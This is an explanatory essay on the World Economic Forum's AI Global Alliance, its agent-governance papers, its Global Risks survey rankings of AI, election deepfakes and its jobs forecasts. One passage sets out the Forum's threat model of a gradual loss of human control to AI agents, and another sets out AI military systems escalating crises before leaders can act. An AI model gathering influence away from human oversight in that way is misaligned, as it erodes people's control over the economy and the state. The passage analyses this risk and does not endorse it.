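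The sequel, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (May 2026), is more practical. Its central idea is that an agent's abilities are separate from its permissions. If the invented bank's system could also waive fees, the bank would have to decide whether to allow this, up to what amount, and when a person must approve. The bank would record these decisions in an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile", a document for each deployment that lists the limits, technical controls, test evidence and names of the people accountable. The paper acknowledges that the comparison with an employee is limited, since an agent has no clear legal status and no reputation to lose. It also points out that many of a company's agents may run on the same foundation model, so one flaw could affect them all at once.

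### From "Governance" to "Global"

By then the body had become the AI Global Alliance. The Forum appears not to have announced or explained the change. In the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*, the description of a January 2025 paper still has the old name, and the May 2026 paper has the new one, so the change probably came between those dates. The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* uses the new name even for the launch in June 2023.

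The stated aims have changed as well. In 2023 the alliance was to speed up work on ethical guidelines and governance frameworks for generative AI, and to get the most economic and social value from it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* now begins with "responsible and impactful AI adoption" to transform industries and strengthen national competitiveness, and mentions governance later in the same sentence. The seven workstreams include one on "AI-first enterprises" and a programme that recognises companies for successful uses of AI. Regulation and technical guardrails still have a workstream each. Of the seven reports on the timeline for the first half of 2026, only the one on agents seems to be mainly about safeguards, judging by the titles.

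Business value was one of the aims from the beginning, so this is a change of emphasis, but it is a fairly large one and the new name suits it.

The alliance had over 200 members in late 2023 and has grown since. One of its current pages lists 603 members from more than 500 organisations, and another lists over 1,200 from more than 600. Neither page is dated.

### Who should write the rules

The main objection to this way of working predates the alliance. Harris Gleckman, a sociologist and former head of the New York office of the UN's trade and development body, argued in *Multi-Stakeholder Governance* (2016) that the Forum wanted to sideline decision-making between governments and replace it with multistakeholder bodies. Common Dreams (2016) reported his related argument that the Forum's model treats voluntary measures as the best way to handle social and environmental problems. Companies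 would then help write the rules and choose which ones to follow.

Gleckman was not writing about AI, but a decade later Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the AI industry. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they went through 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of the industry bending regulation to its interests, sometimes with the help of governments. Influence over how people discuss AI was among the most frequent kinds. One of their examples is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies helped draft it, and the text grew weaker at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The count reflects what journalists chose to cover, and Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure how far capture extends.

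In the alliance's case, the evidence is mostly about who wrote the papers. IBM, Accenture and Capgemini helped to write them, and all three sell advice on installing AI, so they have a reason to present safety as something a client can manage with good procedures and outside help. But the alliance's documents also include licensing, outside audits and treaty bans, which a pure lobbying effort would probably have left out.

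Around the time of the November 2023 summit, when governments had just signed several declarations on AI, the World Economic Forum published *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration*. It argued that declarations alone "are not sufficient" and that the alliance would bring the parties together to act. It did not answer any critic by name. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* offers a stronger argument for involving companies, putting industry's share of the most notable AI models of 2024 at nearly 90%. But the centre also concludes that companies' participation needs clearer standards of accountability, which the Forum's article barely covers.

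In October 2024, the alliance's regulation group openly acknowledged that the public may worry about regulatory capture. It suggested term limits for advisory board members and disclosure of industry's role in research. The alliance does list its contributors and their employers.

None of this lets the alliance enforce anything. *Regulating Reality (2025)*, an interview study of voluntary guidelines for AI-generated media, suggests what such work can still achieve. People involved in the guidelines called them an important first step that legislators could learn from, and many stressed that the guidelines could not replace regulation. One policy-maker said that companies love the American standards agency NIST "because NIST is voluntary". On this view, the alliance's papers matter mainly if a government or a large buyer adopts them.

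Clear evidence that anyone has adopted the Presidio framework is hard to find. The October 2024 paper advised governments to assess whether the framework suited them, but both documents came from the alliance. When the framework came out, ministers from the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda praised the alliance, but they spoke of taking part in it, not of using the framework. The British government, by contrast, had issued the Forum's procurement advice under its own name.

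The European Union's AI Act requires creators of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them, much as the framework advises, but its negotiators reached their agreement in December 2023, a month before the framework appeared. Company practice is also hard to credit to the alliance, because large AI developers were already using red teams, human feedback and model documentation before 2024. The Presidio AI Framework notes that some organisations had already "shifted left".

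## How the Forum's risk and jobs surveys treat AI

The Forum's most widely quoted figures on AI come from two surveys. The Global Risks Report, published each January, presents ratings by a panel of experts and leaders of how severe each of some 33 risks would be. The Future of Jobs Report, published every two or three years, presents large employers' forecasts for their workforces. Saadia Zahidi, the Forum's head of economic and social work, signed the prefaces of the 2024 and 2026 risk reports. Brende did not sign them, but he spoke publicly about some of the same risks.

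### What a rank measures

For the Global Risks Perception Survey, the Forum polls people in its own network, including executives, academics, officials and members of civil society groups. According to the appendix to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the Forum received 1,564 responses between 12 August and 22 September 2025 and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and any completed in less than two minutes. Of the remaining respondents, 38% came from business and 24% from academia, and more than half lived in Europe or North America.

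Respondents score each risk from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Severity means the impact on people, the economy or the environment worldwide. The Forum ranks the risks by their simple average scores. Only 1,105 people scored any risk, so the rankings are based on fewer people than the headline number of respondents. One of the 33 risks is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", which covers intended and unintended harms from advances in AI.

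The result measures opinion and can't be converted into a probability. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe within ten years. The question asks for the "likely impact", so she might enter 7 because the catastrophe would be terrible, or 2 because it probably won't happen. The average mixes both kinds of answer. Nobody is an expert in all 33 subjects, so most of the scores for AI presumably come from people who know more about other subjects.

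Ranks can also make small differences look large. In the 2024 report's two-year ranking, misinformation came first with an average score of 4.7 on a seven-point scale. AI came 29th with an average of about 3.6, calculated from the distribution of answers, so roughly one point separated two risks that were 28 places apart.

According to the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), the Forum first gave AI its own category in the autumn 2023 survey for that edition. It had previously counted AI among "frontier technologies", along with fields such as biotechnology.

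### Three editions compared

The 2025 figures come from two chapters of that year's report, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2025* (2025) and *Global Risks 2035* (2025). That edition's survey dates come from Zurich North America's *Global Risk Report spells out top risks for 2025 and beyond* (2025).

| Edition | Respondents | Survey dates | Misinformation, 2 years / 10 years | AI, 2 years / 10 years |
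|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,490 | September–October 2023 | 1st / 5th | 29th / 6th |
| 2025 | Over 900 | September–October 2024 | 1st / 5th | 31st / 6th |
| 2026 | 1,302 | August–September 2025 | 2nd / 4th | 30th / 5th |

AI's average scores hardly changed between the 2024 and 2026 editions. Its score for the ten-year outlook went from 5.3 to 5.28, and its score for the two-year outlook fell from about 3.6 to 3.5. AI rose to fifth place because natural resource shortages, which ranked fourth in 2024, dropped below it.

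That is surprising, given how much more capable AI models became between autumn 2023 and autumn 2025. Perhaps the panel had already allowed for this progress, or perhaps the scores reflect a general attitude to AI that new models do little to change. The private sector's share of the sample also fell from 48% to 38%, so the averages could hide a small real shift.

### The reasoning in the AI chapters

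The scores come without reasons. The Forum's staff supply these in separate chapters after consulting outside experts. Zahidi wrote in the 2026 preface that the report offers no predictions and examines worst cases. The chapters are therefore hard to refute and are best read as arguments about how one harm might lead to another.

"AI in charge", from 2024, begins with the concentration of power in a few companies, which dominate most stages of production. Nvidia, for example, had 95% of the market for the graphics chips used in machine learning. The World Economic Forum argued that companies seeking profit and governments seeking a military edge would both move faster than regulators. It also warned that licences for AI models, which the Presidio recommendations had floated, improve oversight but can protect the companies that already have them from new competitors.

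By 2026 the emphasis had moved to jobs. "AI at large" describes a worst case in which competition keeps countries from regulating AI, companies replace workers instead of helping them do more, and new kinds of work appear long after old ones disappear. Families then cut their spending, which could start a recession, and indebted governments can do little to help. The economy becomes permanently "K-shaped", with some incomes rising while others fall. The Forum thought the political danger would be greatest if managers and professionals lost their jobs, and wrote of a "white-collar rust belt", much the same image that Brende had used in São Paulo two months before.

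Each step is plausible, but the chapter gives little indication of how likely the whole sequence is. It quotes one forecast of 78 million additional jobs worldwide by 2030, and another in which AI eliminates up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years and raises unemployment to 10–20%. The second outcome would be a social emergency, but the Forum did not try to judge which forecast was more likely.

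The chapter then discusses what would happen to people who had an income but no work. It cites a review of studies that links unemployment to depression and anxiety even in countries with welfare states. This is decent evidence about unemployment today, but weaker evidence about a society where many people live on a basic income, because some of the distress may come from being out of work when most other adults have jobs.

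The Forum called a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies". It meant a gradual loss, an idea it took from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. For example, a company might let AI agents negotiate with suppliers because they do it well, and a ministry might let software set priorities. Each decision makes sense by itself, but after enough of them, people are left with little influence over the economy or the state, even though no machine seized power. The Presidio recommendations had left this subject out, but the Forum now gave it a few paragraphs in its best-known report.

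The two chapters make nearly the same argument about war. Rival powers often test each other, for instance by flying fighter jets close to a border, and experienced officers know that this is usually a signal, not an attack. An AI system might not recognize the difference. If it mistakes a missile test for an attack and the other side's system responds, a crisis could escalate in seconds, before any leader can make a phone call. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision is a limited safeguard, since that person may trust the system too much or be looking at fabricated footage. Each military also fears falling behind, which gives it a reason to deploy systems before testing them properly.

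The 2026 chapter ends by calling for minimum standards on safety, transparency and ethics, above all for military, biometric and large-scale decision-making systems, and says this would take cooperation like that on nuclear or biological weapons. International inspectors can measure a country's uranium, but the 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspectors, partly because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. AI looks more like the biological case, since people can copy a model in minutes and use it for civilian or military work. The chapter's main recommendation therefore depends on norms and means of verification that, according to the same chapter, are unlikely to arrive in time, and the voluntary guardrails of the Forum's own AI alliance would be no substitute for them.

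### The warning about elections

One of the Forum's warnings was specific enough to check. In January 2024 it expected close to three billion people to vote over the following two years, and argued that false information could undermine the legitimacy of the governments they elected and lead to violence or even terrorism. Its reasoning was that anyone could now produce convincing fakes, that social media companies would be overwhelmed, and that a fake could stir people up even with a label on it. (It also saw the opposite danger, that governments would use the threat as an excuse for censorship.)

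The 2026 report cites an article that contradicts much of this. *The apocalypse that wasn't* (Schneier and Sanders, 2024) reviewed a year of elections in 72 countries and concluded that the feared "death of truth" had not happened, or at least not because of AI. A robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary, but it seemed to make little difference. The article also describes useful applications, such as the AI avatar that Takahiro Anno, an obscure candidate for governor of Tokyo, used to answer 8,600 questions from voters. He finished fifth out of 56. The article is good evidence that no catastrophe occurred, but weaker evidence that the fakes had no effect, because Schneier and Sanders did not measure their effect.

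Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan responded to the Forum by name in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They found no intent to deceive in half of the 78 cases, and argued that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or to use it for promotion, because deception had legal and reputational consequences.

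The Forum reasoned that making fakes easier to produce could lead to failing governments. For that to happen, many people have to see a fake, believe it and act differently because of it, which seems to have been harder to achieve than producing the fake. This is an objection to the Forum's explanation more than to its ranking, because the survey's misinformation category includes every kind of false information, and a popular politician can do a lot of harm by lying without AI.

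The panel again ranked misinformation first in September and October 2024, after India, Mexico, Britain and the European Union had held their elections.

AI-made political material has since become much more common. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million in the 2026 campaign, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Candidates in both parties used them. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, had expected Republicans to benefit most because they were adopting the technology faster. Some of the advertisements were hard to mistake for news. One, described in the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns*, showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democratic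 colleagues. It carried a disclosure, but some other advertisements did not.

Safeguards were also uneven. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. Chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made them themselves.

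Money spent on advertisements does not show that they changed any votes. The midterms also took place ten months after the Forum's two-year period ended. If later research finds that AI fakes did serious damage in 2026, the Forum will have predicted a real danger too early, and its forecast will still have been little help to officials who had to prepare for 2024.

### Why AI ranks low now and high later

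In all three editions, the panel ranked AI near the bottom of the two-year risk list and near the top of the ten-year list. In 2026, AI rose more places between the two lists than any other risk. This is probably because respondents expect AI to become more powerful and to spread into systems where its failures would matter more.

The survey's categories probably also explain part of the gap. Respondents worried about deepfakes next year can give a high score to misinformation, which ranked second on the two-year list in 2026. Those worried about AI-assisted hacking can choose cyber insecurity, which ranked sixth, and layoffs fit under unemployment. "Adverse outcomes of AI" then covers only the remaining risks, many of which are remote or hard to picture.

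Events in 2026 fit this explanation. Ahmed recounts that in October OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had placed almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets. This is a harm from AI, but many respondents would classify it as misinformation, along with the campaign fakes.

Other answers from 2025 show more immediate concern. When the Forum asked the same panel which risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, 4% chose AI, which put it eighth. In a separate survey, 11,000 business leaders each picked five risks to their own country over the next two years. AI came first in three countries, including Germany and Kuwait, and in the top five in 20.

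The panel voted before the events of 2026, so its rankings do not reflect them. A risk can rank low for severity and still need early action, but a minister might read "30th" as a reason to wait. If a treaty takes eight years to negotiate and the harm arrives in ten, the work has to begin almost at once. The World Economic Forum warned against complacency when AI fell to 31st in 2025.

### The Future of Jobs Reports

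For these reports, the Forum asks large employers which jobs they expect to grow or shrink over roughly five years, and why. It then uses employment statistics from the International Labour Organization to scale up the answers. The 2025 edition drew on more than 1,000 employers with 14 million workers in 55 economies.

| Edition | Forecast to | Jobs created | Jobs displaced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
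| 2018 | 2022 | 133 million | 75 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2025 | 97 million | 85 million | +12 million |
| 2023 | 2027 | 69 million | 83 million | −14 million |
| 2025 | 2030 | 170 million | 92 million | +78 million |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show that employers became more pessimistic until 2023 and more optimistic afterwards. The 2018 and 2020 forecasts dealt with work shifting between people and machines, while the 2023 and 2025 forecasts include every major cause, such as ageing populations, climate policy and slow growth. The 2023 figures also refer to 673 million existing jobs, and the 2025 figures to 1.2 billion.

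For a town with 1,000 jobs, the 2025 forecast would mean that about 77 disappear and 142 new ones appear by 2030, a net gain of 65. The 77 people who lost their jobs wouldn't necessarily get the new ones, which may be in another industry or need other skills. Across a whole country, the new jobs may also be hundreds of miles away.

AI accounts for only a small part of the job gains and losses that employers expect. They attributed 11 million of the 170 million new jobs to AI and information processing, and 9 million of the 92 million lost ones, a net gain of 2 million. They expected robots and autonomous systems to remove 5 million more jobs than they create. Most of the overall gain comes from other sources, and farmworkers top the list of growing occupations. Similarly, in the 2023 edition, AI and machine learning specialists were the fastest-growing occupation, at 40%, but that came to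 only a million jobs.

The Forum itself has blurred this distinction. "AI at large" gives the 170 million and 92 million figures in the same sentence as the finding that 86% of companies expect AI to transform their business, as if they were all effects of AI. A reader could easily conclude that employers expect AI to create a net 78 million jobs, about 39 times the real figure.

Employers' expectations are useful because employers do the hiring, but they gave these answers in 2024, before AI agents could do much of an office worker's job. The forecasts are also nearly impossible to check, because statistics agencies' counts of clerks don't show how many lost their jobs to software and how many to a recession.

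Studies of actual employment avoid part of the problem by comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is compatible with the small net gain that employers forecast, because total employment can rise while one group loses many jobs. It also gives some support to the worry in "AI at large" about graduates who can't start a career.

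The cause is still in dispute. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, explains at least part of Canada's decline.
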